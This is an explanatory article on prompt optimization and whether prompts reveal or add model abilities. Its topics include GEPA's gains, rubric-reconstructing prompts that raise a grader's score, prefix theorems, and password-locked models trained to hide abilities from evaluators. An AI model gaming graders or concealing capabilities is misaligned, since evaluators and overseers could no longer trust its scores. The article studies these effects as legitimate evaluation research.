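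The form of a winning prompt also depends on the request given to the prompt-writing model. For these tasks, Cho and colleagues showed the model five solved items and asked what instruction a friend had followed to produce them. Many of its prompts therefore include rambling text about the friend. For harder reasoning tasks, they used Qwen3 8B and a request adapted from GEPA, and the winning prompts they show are mostly plain rules. One lists the usual order of English adjectives, from opinion and size to material and purpose.

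Qwen3 8B scored 99.0% on adjective order with GFlowPO's prompts and between 96.3% and 99.3% with prompts from each of six other optimizers. Unless every optimizer's prompts stated the order, Qwen3 8B probably already had that knowledge. The model that wrote a winning prompt may have included a rule because it seemed relevant, even if the tested model didn't need it.

### Knowledge from a chip's manuals

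The best evidence that the prompts added capability the model lacked is the gain on AMD's chip, where GEPA wrote its prompts using the technical manuals. GPT-4o had to write kernels, small programs that run directly on the chip, and was scored on the share of the vector hardware they used.

Agrawal and colleagues compared several ways of getting this knowledge to GPT-4o:

| Method | Average use of the vector hardware |
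|---|---|
| GPT-4o, up to ten attempts with compiler errors | 4.25% |
| The same, with access to manual passages while it works | 16.33% |
| The same, with MIPROv2 as well | 19.03% |
| One GEPA prompt, without access to the manuals | 26.85% |
| The full GEPA search, without access to the manuals while writing | 30.52% |

Some of the kernels from the full search reached 70%. The full search could look for a better solution to each task separately, so the single prompt, which gained 22.6 points, is the better test of what one text can add.

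AMD had only recently introduced this design, and GPT-4o's training data probably contained little about it. The experiment is therefore close to the case of the missing drug dose, where the prompt supplies a fact that the weights don't contain. GPT-4o scored 4.25% even with ten attempts and the compiler's error messages. When it could also read the manual passages, its score almost quadrupled.

The GEPA prompt did better still, although GPT-4o couldn't consult the manuals when using it. Raw passages may be hard to apply, while a prompt revised after many failed attempts can state which rules matter and what usually goes wrong. GPT-4o still needed its programming skill to write each kernel, but much of what it had lacked was knowledge about the chip.

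Agrawal's team also ran GEPA on 35 tasks for an older Nvidia chip, using CUDA, a programming system that GPT-4o certainly knew. At first, almost none of GPT-4o's kernels ran faster than the standard version in PyTorch, a common software library. After the search, kernels for more than 20% of the tasks did. A long search with feedback can thus produce large gains even on a well-known platform, and some of the AMD gain may also have come from the search.

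Both experiments are preliminary, and their final scores come from the same tasks GEPA used for optimization. The most useful follow-up would be to test the single AMD prompt on kernels not used in the search. If the prompt contains general knowledge about the chip, most of the gain should remain.

### The grader's own rules

A prompt can also contain information about how the grader awards points. Yang and Li found this in GEPA's winning prompt for a financial analysis task with OpenAI's gpt-6. GEPA had received feedback on where failed answers lost points and used it to reconstruct part of the scoring rubric. One section of the prompt requires the summary to follow a fixed two-template format, tells the model to list figures under specified names, and warns that violations lead to a failing score.

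Yang and Li removed this section and ran the rest of the prompt again:

| Prompt | Score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | .7039 | .41 |
| GEPA's prompt without the rubric section | .8092 | .617 |
| GEPA's full prompt | .8441 | .687 |

Yang and Li attribute .035 of the full .140 gain to the reconstructed rubric and the other .105 to better instructions, which clarified accounting terms and the order of calculations.

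The paper also gives a score of .8914 for GEPA on the same task. That would be a gain of .1875 over the baseline, so the .14 and its division into two parts must refer to the .8441. Yang and Li don't explain the .047 difference between the two GEPA scores, which is more than the amount they attribute to the rubric. Repeated runs of a baseline prompt on the same day varied by only about .007, so random variation between runs is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The higher score may come from a different version of the prompt or run of the search.

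The split is therefore rough. On the default test set of 20 examples, .035 is 0.7 points out of 20. Yang and Li also tested the rubric section only by removing it from the finished prompt. Adding it to the baseline prompt instead might have produced more or less of the gain, because the effect of one part can depend on the other.

All three scores are close to the average of the accuracy figure and a perfect mark for format. For the full prompt, for example,

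(.687 + 1) / 2 ≈ .844

If the grader combines them this way, the output format was fine from the start and the whole gain came from accuracy. But removing the rubric section also lowered accuracy by 7 points, so the accuracy score must partly depend on things like following the right template. A rise from .41 to .687 therefore doesn't mean that gpt-6 got that much better at finance.

Whether the rubric section counts as cheating depends on what the template is for. If a client needs summaries in that form, the baseline prompt should have mentioned it, and adding it removes an obstacle. If the template only satisfies the grader, the score rises without any benefit to a user. The better instructions are also only partial evidence that the model already had the capability, since the order of calculations can be a convention that an analyst has to learn from someone.

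The feedback didn't help every model. With Alibaba's qwen3.8-flash, the same method gained only .0024 on the same task. Either the search missed a useful prompt for that model, or the model couldn't use one.

### Why GEPA's prompts work on another model

The prompts that GEPA produced with Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score by 9.0 points when reused unchanged. MIPROv2 and TextGrad gained less (5.6 and 6.1 points), although both optimized their prompts on GPT-4.1 mini itself. GEPA's score on HotpotQA rose 27.7 points, which was about half of its total gain over the six benchmarks.

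One explanation is that the prompts help because of the information they contain. Qwen3 8B, the weaker model, wrote them, so they are unlikely to have supplied general skills that GPT-4.1 mini lacked. But they could supply information that Qwen3 8B drew from the training questions and the grader's feedback, which GPT-4.1 mini's seed prompts left out.

Separate prompt searches with Qwen3 and GPT-4.1 mini produced prompts for HotpotQA's second query that explain the task the same way, though a published Qwen3 prompt is much shorter. In both, the query has to find documents that the first search missed, use clues from the summary and avoid repeating the original question. On GSM8K, by contrast, OPRO's four proposing models produced four quite different phrases.

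The other explanation is that both models had the same hidden ability and the same text brought it out. The two explanations can both be true, since a model also needs the skill to follow the prompt, and each probably accounts for part of the gain.

Rewording the prompts would help to separate explanations, which should work about as well in different words, from triggers, which may stop working. The gap between APE's phrase and the human-written one shows how much wording can matter for a trigger.

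### Trivia that ruins a score

Useless text can also lower a score sharply. The trivia prompt that GEPA found when run in reverse cut GPT-5 mini's score on AIME-2025 from 76% to 10% (from 114 correct answers out of 150 to 15). The search used only AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, so the harmful wording carried over to new problems. Agrawal's team blames irrelevant details combined with a strict formatting rule, which led the model to copy the placeholder for the final answer.

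The trivia may not be the main cause, because the search also reworded the formatting rule. Under the clean prompt, the answer must be "in exactly the format" of the placeholder. Under the harmful one, it must be formatted "exactly as" the placeholder, which is easier to take literally. Testing the new wording without the trivia would show which change mattered more. Either way, the weights were the same and the model failed mainly on format, so the 10% is very weak evidence about GPT-5 mini's mathematical ability.

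### Which changes go with higher scores

We can't tell from reading individual prompts whether some kinds of content help in general. Gong and Wen collected about 20,000 comparisons between a prompt and its revision, but their main analysis uses only the 2,095 from DSPy. They used the other 17,708, from TextGrad and GEPA, to check whether the effects pointed in the same direction.

GPT-4o rated the prompts from 1 to 10 on features such as clarity, politeness and redundancy. For each feature and type of task, Gong and Wen compared revisions that raised the rating with revisions that didn't, and weighted the data to make the starting prompts more comparable. Of the 60 tests, 11 were significant at the 5% level, compared with about three expected by chance. Only two remained significant after correcting for the number of tests: the gain from self-monitoring advice and the loss from redundancy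 on sequential tasks.

A separate set of 15 tests checked for particular phrases in the revisions, and two of those results also remained significant after correction. Reminders such as "make sure to" were associated with a loss of 10.3 points on mathematics, and requests to be brief or simple with a loss of 8.3 points on logic. Gong and Wen suggest that a request for brevity may suppress step-by-step reasoning. If so, it would reduce the model's computation, the opposite of the effect of "Break this down".

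The result for mathematics is weaker than it looks because it comes mostly from one benchmark, MultiArith, where the loss was 27.7 points, compared with 1.9 on GSM8K. Starting accuracy in mathematics also averaged 97%, so a revision could lower it much more than raise it.

Two ways of measuring the same feature can also give very different results. Gong and Wen found that more or better solved examples were associated with a gain of 1.7 points in mathematics when GPT-4o rated the examples, but 32 points when the examples were counted directly. Because accuracy started at 97%, a 32-point gain is hard to explain unless many revisions were restoring accuracy that earlier ones had lost.

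The finding about redundancy has a similar problem. Gong and Wen use word count as a rough check on it and report that the two agree. But on sequential tasks, longer prompts were associated with a gain of 9.7 points and more redundant ones with a loss of 6.0. These results don't contradict each other, since a longer prompt may contain useful detail as well as padding, but the word count doesn't confirm the finding.

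## Whether a prompt can build an ability or only call one up

Guessing how a model used a prompt by reading the prompt is error-prone. Some researchers have instead tried to prove what a prompt can do to a model with fixed weights. Others have deliberately hidden abilities in models and tested which methods recover them.

The proofs appear to conflict. A 2023 proof suggests that prompts mostly select among skills already in the weights, while later proofs show that, with suitable weights, a prompt can specify any computation.

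### What a prefix can't change

In each layer of a transformer, an attention step lets every token draw information from the tokens before it, and the weights determine how a token divides its attention among them. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) worked out how putting extra material in front of the input affects that division.

The extra material can be an ordinary prompt made of tokens, a soft prompt made of vectors (lists of numbers) that needn't match any word, or a prefix, which adds such vectors at every layer. A soft prompt can reproduce any ordinary prompt, and a prefix can reproduce any soft prompt, so an ordinary prompt can't do anything that a prefix can't.

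Suppose that a token gives input token j a share aⱼ of its attention, and that a prefix then takes a share p for itself. The new share is

a′ⱼ = (1 − p) × aⱼ

If three input tokens had 60%, 30% and 10% of the attention and the prefix takes half, they are left with 30%, 15% and 5%. The token that got most of the attention before still gets most of it. The output of the attention step becomes

t′ = p × v + (1 − p) × t

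where t is the old output and v depends only on the prefix. So a prefix of one vector can push the layer's output in one fixed direction, and a longer prefix offers a mixture of several directions. Fine-tuning has no such restriction, because it can change how the tokens attend to each other.

This holds for any weights, but only within one layer. The altered output goes on to the next layer, where it can change the attention pattern, although Petrov and colleagues show that fine-tuning can still make changes there that a prefix can't. The result also doesn't necessarily cover prompts placed after the question, such as a phrase that begins the model's answer. And it describes how a layer processes a given set of tokens, while chain of thought changes that set.

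### Four toy tasks

Petrov and colleagues then trained very small transformers on lists of digits, so that they knew exactly which skills each model had practised. One model learned only to sort lists in ascending order. Another kind of model learned four tasks: sorting up, sorting down, adding 1 to every digit and adding 2. Nothing in its input indicated which task to do, so it picked more or less at random. The researchers left the weights alone and trained a prefix for each target task:

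| Skills in training | Target task | No prefix | With a prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting up | Sorting down | 0% | 0% |
| All four tasks | One of the four | 22–25% | 90–98% |
| All four tasks | Sorting up, then adding 1 | 0% | 93% |
| All four tasks | Counting how often each digit occurs | 0% | 1% |

The second row shows a prompt gain of about 70 points that, by design, reveals ability the model already had. The model had all four skills, and the prefix indicated which one to use.

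Such models can learn to sort in descending order and to count. Fine-tuning taught the first model to do the sorting task with 85% accuracy. On the counting task, a small update to the weights reached 92%, while a prefix with the same number of adjustable values scored 0%.

The third row is harder to classify because the model had never sorted a list and added 1 in the same task, and it scored 0% before the prefix. Petrov and colleagues describe this as combining existing skills, which seems fair, but someone could just as reasonably call the combination a new ability that the prefix created. If a model can combine thousands of skills, most of what we ordinarily call learning could also be described as combining existing skills.

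Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, reach a related conclusion through Bayesian statistics. They treat a trained network as a predictor that starts with expectations from its training tasks and updates them on the prompt. In symbols,

P(task | prompt) ∝ P(prompt | task) × P(task)

A prompt can raise a task's probability from 25% to nearly 100%, as in the second row. If the task starts at zero probability, no prompt can raise it, and the weights have to change. The 93% in the third row suggests that even small networks don't fit the simplest version of this account, in which each training task is a separate item on a list.

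### A prompt that contains a program

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, proved that a single fixed transformer can compute every computable function, given the right prompt for each. The prompt contains a program for a simple machine that reads and writes 0s and 1s on two tapes. The program for flipping one bit on tape A looks roughly like this:

1. If the current cell is 1, go to step 4.
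2. Write 1.
3. Halt.
4. Write 0.
5. Halt.

The weights only carry out the prompt's instructions. The model records each step in a chain of thought so that it can recover the machine's state as it goes. The chain of thought needed for a computation of t steps grows no faster than t log t.

Qiu and colleagues rule out two trivial explanations. The weights can't have memorised every function, because there are infinitely many functions and finitely many weights. The prompt can't be a table of answers, because it is finite and has to work for inputs of any length.

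The theorem has strong conditions, though. Qiu and colleagues built the weights by hand to run these programs. They assume exact arithmetic and a chain of thought as long as the computation requires. They also replace ordinary attention with a version that uses only the highest-scoring tokens.

*Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion without chain of thought. It shows that one attention head, again with weights chosen for the purpose, can approximate any continuous function on a sphere given the right prefix. Each prefix vector marks a point on the sphere and the function's value there, and the head blends the values of the points closest to the input.

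The prefix may have to be extremely long. For a sphere in nine dimensions, the bound on its length grows as ε⁻³⁷⁸, where ε is the acceptable error. Halving the error multiplies the bound by 2³⁷⁸, or about 10¹¹⁴. A prefix as long as the bound is guaranteed to be enough, and much shorter ones might work, but the theorem is not practical advice.

### Random weights

*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) proves that a soft prompt can make an untrained transformer, with a single attention layer and random weights, approximate any function from a broad class of reasonably smooth ones. This largely answers the possible objection that hand-built weights prove little because their designer put the useful mechanisms there.

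The prompt is built from n sampled points x₁, …, xₙ of the function and their values y₁, …, yₙ. It makes the attention layer compute approximately

f̂(x) = Σ K(x, xᵢ) yᵢ / Σ K(x, xᵢ)

where K is larger the closer xᵢ is to x. In other words, the answer for a new point is an average of the known values, with the nearest ones counting most. Hsu and Lai conclude that, for this kind of expressive power, "pretraining is optional".

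A random network has no existing ability for a prompt to reveal, so this is the strongest theoretical case for the view that prompts can add abilities. Everything specific to the function comes from the sampled values in the prompt, and the network only averages them.

Such a prompt is still very different from an engineered prompt for GPT-4. Its vectors don't correspond to words, and someone has to calculate them for a particular set of random weights. The number of vectors needed for greater accuracy also rises quickly with the number of dimensions. For functions without sudden jumps in value (Lipschitz functions), halving the error bound takes about 4 times as many vectors in two dimensions and 64 times as many in ten.

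### Limits on ordinary text

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, studied prompts made of ordinary tokens. They proved that, for some sets of questions, no fixed transformer can be prompted into giving every possible set of answers if the prompt's length is at most polynomial in the answer's length.

Prompts much shorter than the answer have little effect on its later parts. If the prompt is vastly longer than the answer, the question has little influence, and the model tends to give the same answer to all questions that share a length and last token.

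The result on short prompts is compatible with the 46-point gain from "Break this down". The result applies only to answers longer than some threshold, which depends on the model and could be enormous. It also measures the average probability of each token in one exact answer text, whereas a short prompt that changes only the start of a solution can easily change whether the final number is right.

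Yu and colleagues also proved that finding the best prompt is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method can find it in every case. This is another reason to treat a failed search as weak evidence that no good prompt exists.

### Why the theorems don't contradict each other

Here are the conditions side by side:

| Result | Fixed weights | Prompt | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov and colleagues, 2023 | Any | Prefix | Can't change relative attention within the same layer |
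| Petrov and colleagues, 2024 | Built for the purpose | Prefix | Can approximate any continuous function on a sphere |
| Qiu and colleagues | Built for the purpose | Tokens, plus unlimited chain of thought | Can specify any computable function |
| Hsu and Lai | Random, one layer | Soft prompt | Can approximate any function in a smooth class |
| Yu and colleagues | Any | Tokens, limited length | Can't produce every possible set of answers |

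The positive results hold for some weights or, in Hsu and Lai's case, for almost all random weights in a one-layer network. They don't require the prompt to change how input tokens attend to each other. Qiu's transformer already has the attention pattern it needs to run a program. Petrov's doctoral thesis, *Universal In-context Approximation* (2025), which includes both of the earlier papers, resolves the conflict in the same way. The prompt works through attention's ability to approximate smooth functions and leaves attention over the input unchanged.

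Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) proved in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* that some strong transformer can approximate a whole class of functions through its prompts. They also proved that, for a given single transformer layer, there are datasets that no prompt of any length can make it memorise.

Yu and colleagues explain that their negative result doesn't contradict Qiu's because Qiu's transformer is a special construction. The attention mechanism probably matters too, because Qiu's version can put all its weight on one token of a very long prompt, whereas ordinary attention always gives every token some weight.

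### Why unchanged weights don't settle the matter

When a new prompt raises a model's score, the weights stay the same, but this alone doesn't show that the model already had the ability. Qiu's transformer goes from scoring nothing on multiplication to 100% when its prompt contains a program for multiplication, with no change to its weights. If it already had that ability, then it also had the ability to do every other computable task, including those nobody has thought of yet, so saying "the model already had it" no longer distinguishes one ability from another.

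A defender of the revealed reading can fairly object that GPT-4, unlike Qiu's model, wasn't built by hand to execute tape programs, and the theorems don't establish how closely real models resemble Qiu's. But real models do follow written instructions, though imperfectly, and the prompt that taught GPT-4o about AMD's chip worked partly because GPT-4o could apply rules it had probably never seen. Trained models are probably somewhere between a fixed set of skills and a general interpreter, and closer to the interpreter as they get better at following instructions.

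A prompt's length gives some idea of whether it is building an ability or calling one up. With a vocabulary of four tokens, there are 4⁴ = 256 ways to assign an answer token to each question token, but a prompt of one ordinary token can select at most four of them, and the weights determine which four. Petrov and colleagues proved in 2023 that, in a transformer built for it, a single soft vector can select any of the 256, because its numbers can encode the whole assignment.

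A short text prompt can only choose among behaviours that the weights already make available, while a page-long prompt can include a procedure.

### Abilities hidden behind a password

Proofs about what is possible can't settle whether a particular model had an ability before it was prompted. To test this, it helps to study models whose abilities are known in advance. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a certain password. Without it, the models imitated a much weaker model.

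For programming, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on GPT-4's solutions. They then trained a locked version to imitate this strong model's answers when the prompt contained the password, and those of Pythia, a 1-billion-parameter model, when it did not. They did much the same for mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explanations of bugs in code, and also used a toy task.

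The password contains no programming knowledge, so the gain from adding it comes entirely from ability the model already had. An evaluator who doesn't know the password sees the model program poorly, and could try many sensible prompts without discovering that it can do better.

Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model exhibits a capability when it performs well on a task, and that it possesses the capability if some "reasonable" prompt gets it to do so. A prompt is reasonable if it doesn't itself provide the capability. For translating single French words, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to act as a professional translator but couldn't include a French–English dictionary. This definition is close to Harding and Sharadin's view that success under one good set of conditions is enough to show a capability, but it explicitly excludes prompts that contain the skill.

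The researchers then tried to recover the hidden abilities by fine-tuning without the password. A single good demonstration often restored most of the performance on tasks that required a long answer, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. One likely reason is that a whole program contains far more information than a single letter.

Fine-tuning on one type of problem also unlocked the model's abilities on other types, including abilities locked with a different password. One demonstration can't teach a model to program, so we should expect these results if the model already had the ability. Poor demonstrations worked less well. When they came from a weaker model, the locked model outperformed that model but did worse than it does with the password.

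### Which methods recover a hidden ability

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting with other ways of recovering such abilities, using multiple-choice questions and a programming task. Some of the models had ordinary password locks. Others had a new lock based on circuit-breaking, training that disrupts a model's internal activity on selected material, to make the ability harder to recover.

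| | Multiple-choice questions | Programming, circuit-broken models |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Recovered the ability with both kinds of lock | Failed |
| Steering | Failed | Failed |
| Fine-tuning | | Recovered the ability |

Steering means changing the model's internal activity directly while it runs. Combining methods seemed to help. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning whenever an evaluator has access to the model's weights.

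The programming result shows that prompting can fail to elicit an ability a model has. The password could still call up the ability, so it was certainly in the weights, but prompts without the password did not. The same might be true of some of the hard expert questions on which Yang and Li's optimized prompts made no difference.

### The test nobody has run properly

Planting abilities in models shows how often a method finds an ability that is there. To interpret a prompt gain, we also need to know how often an engineered prompt raises the score of a model that lacks the ability. Similarly, a medical test that detects 90% of cases isn't much use if it also comes back positive for most healthy people.

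Suppose that half of all models have some ability, and that a prompt search produces a large gain in 90% of them. If it also produces one in 5% of the models without the ability, a large gain means that the ability was there with probability

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.05) ≈ 95%

If it does so in 60% of them, the probability is only 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.60) = 60%. Nobody seems to know which of these invented figures is closer to the truth for optimizers like GEPA.

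The toy experiments with lists of digits come closest to a matching test. The models definitely lacked two of the skills, and prefixes raised scores on those by 0 and 1 points. This gives some support to the revealed reading, since a trained prefix is in principle more powerful than a text prompt. Petrov and colleagues suggest using prefixes as a diagnostic, reasoning that a model probably lacks a needed skill if no prefix helps. But these tiny models couldn't follow instructions, so an explanation of the task could hardly have helped them.

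*Probing via Prompting* (2022) includes a different control, a version of GPT-2 with random weights. Trained prefixes scored barely better than a program that always gives the most common answer. That was still far above chance, because the prefix seemed to have learned from the training examples which answer was most common. If 70% of the correct answers in a test are "yes", a prompt can get a useless model to 70% by making it say "yes" every time. A gain over random guessing therefore isn't enough to show that a model already had an ability, and researchers should also compare the result with the score from always giving the most common answer.

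By Hsu and Lai's theorem, for almost any smooth function, there is a soft prompt that makes a one-layer network compute it. But training a prefix on GPT-2 with random weights found little beyond the most common answer. The tasks and networks differ, but prompts that build an ability from nothing may be rare in practice even if they are common in theory.

A proper test could start from the password-locked models that Greenblatt and colleagues trained from scratch. One could train a twin of such a model on only the weak answers, then run the same prompt optimizer on both without the password. If the locked model improves and its twin doesn't, the optimizer has revealed an ability the locked model already had. If both improve equally, the prompt has probably supplied the ability. Both models would need to be good enough at reading instructions for the result to be very informative about current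 models, and training them to that level would take more compute than the simple design suggests.

### How little training it takes

Another approach is to measure how small a change can produce the ability. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) did this with fine-tuning. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters (individual weights) closed up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters.

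A 7-billion-parameter model has 70 million times as many parameters as the 100 trained in this experiment. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters can store at most 200 bytes, about as much as 35 words of plain text. Everything the model learned from the training examples had to fit into that space. It's hard to see how 200 bytes could contain the skill to solve the tasks, so most of that skill must have been in the other parameters already. The same reasoning applies to the single demonstration that brought out a programming model's ability.

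The argument is weaker for the rest of the gap, because ten thousand parameters can hold 20,000 bytes, enough for several pages of facts. Part of the easily recovered half may also come from answering in the right format, as with Llama 2 on medical questions.

The study presents its method as a possible way to tell elicitation from teaching, but here too, confirming that it works requires models known to lack the skill.

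By this measure, changing only the prompt can be a larger intervention than it seems. A 1,000-token prompt from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry up to about 15,600 bits, ten times as much as the 100 parameters.

### Who needs to know the difference

AI developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, before deciding whether to release them. Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of hacking tasks with a plain prompt and 60% with a better one that took an afternoon to write. The evaluator should report 60% whether the better prompt built the ability or only called it up, because anyone with access to the model could write the same prompt.

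Greenblatt's definition seems too narrow for this purpose. It excludes the prompt with the dictionary, but a user can paste in a dictionary or a public manual on breaking into networks. The evaluator cares about how hard the prompt is to obtain. A gain that depends on confidential documents is less worrying than one that depends on a web search, although both rely on information from outside the weights.

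Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit for such gains. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor g for which

score(training compute C, with the enhancement) = score(training compute g × C, without it)

A prompting method has a compute-equivalent gain of 5 if it raises a model's score as much as training with five times the compute would. Davidson and colleagues reviewed prompting methods along with tools, programs built around a model, ways of choosing among several answers, and ways of generating training data. Most of these enhancements had a compute-equivalent gain above 5, and some had one above 20.

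Those figures describe 2023 models and come from a review of published results, not new experiments. Prompting methods may help models less if they already reason at length by default. The unit also doesn't distinguish between sources of a gain, which suits someone who wants to forecast risk. A prompt full of facts and a prompt that says "Break this down" could both be rated at a factor of 5.

Someone who wants to know why a model failed needs to know whether it already had the ability. If the ability is in the weights, a developer can fix the failure with a better prompt or a little fine-tuning. If it isn't, the developer has to supply the missing knowledge in every prompt or train the model further.

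Whether a prompt builds an ability or only calls one up matters most when a developer has tried to remove a dangerous ability. Greenblatt and colleagues point to growing evidence that many removal techniques only hide abilities, which users can bring back with the right prompt. Suppose a model has stopped answering questions about a dangerous procedure, and a tester gets it to answer them again. The removal failed if the tester used only a short phrase with no technical content. But if the prompt included two pages from a textbook, the removal may have worked, and the model may only be repeating what it has just read.
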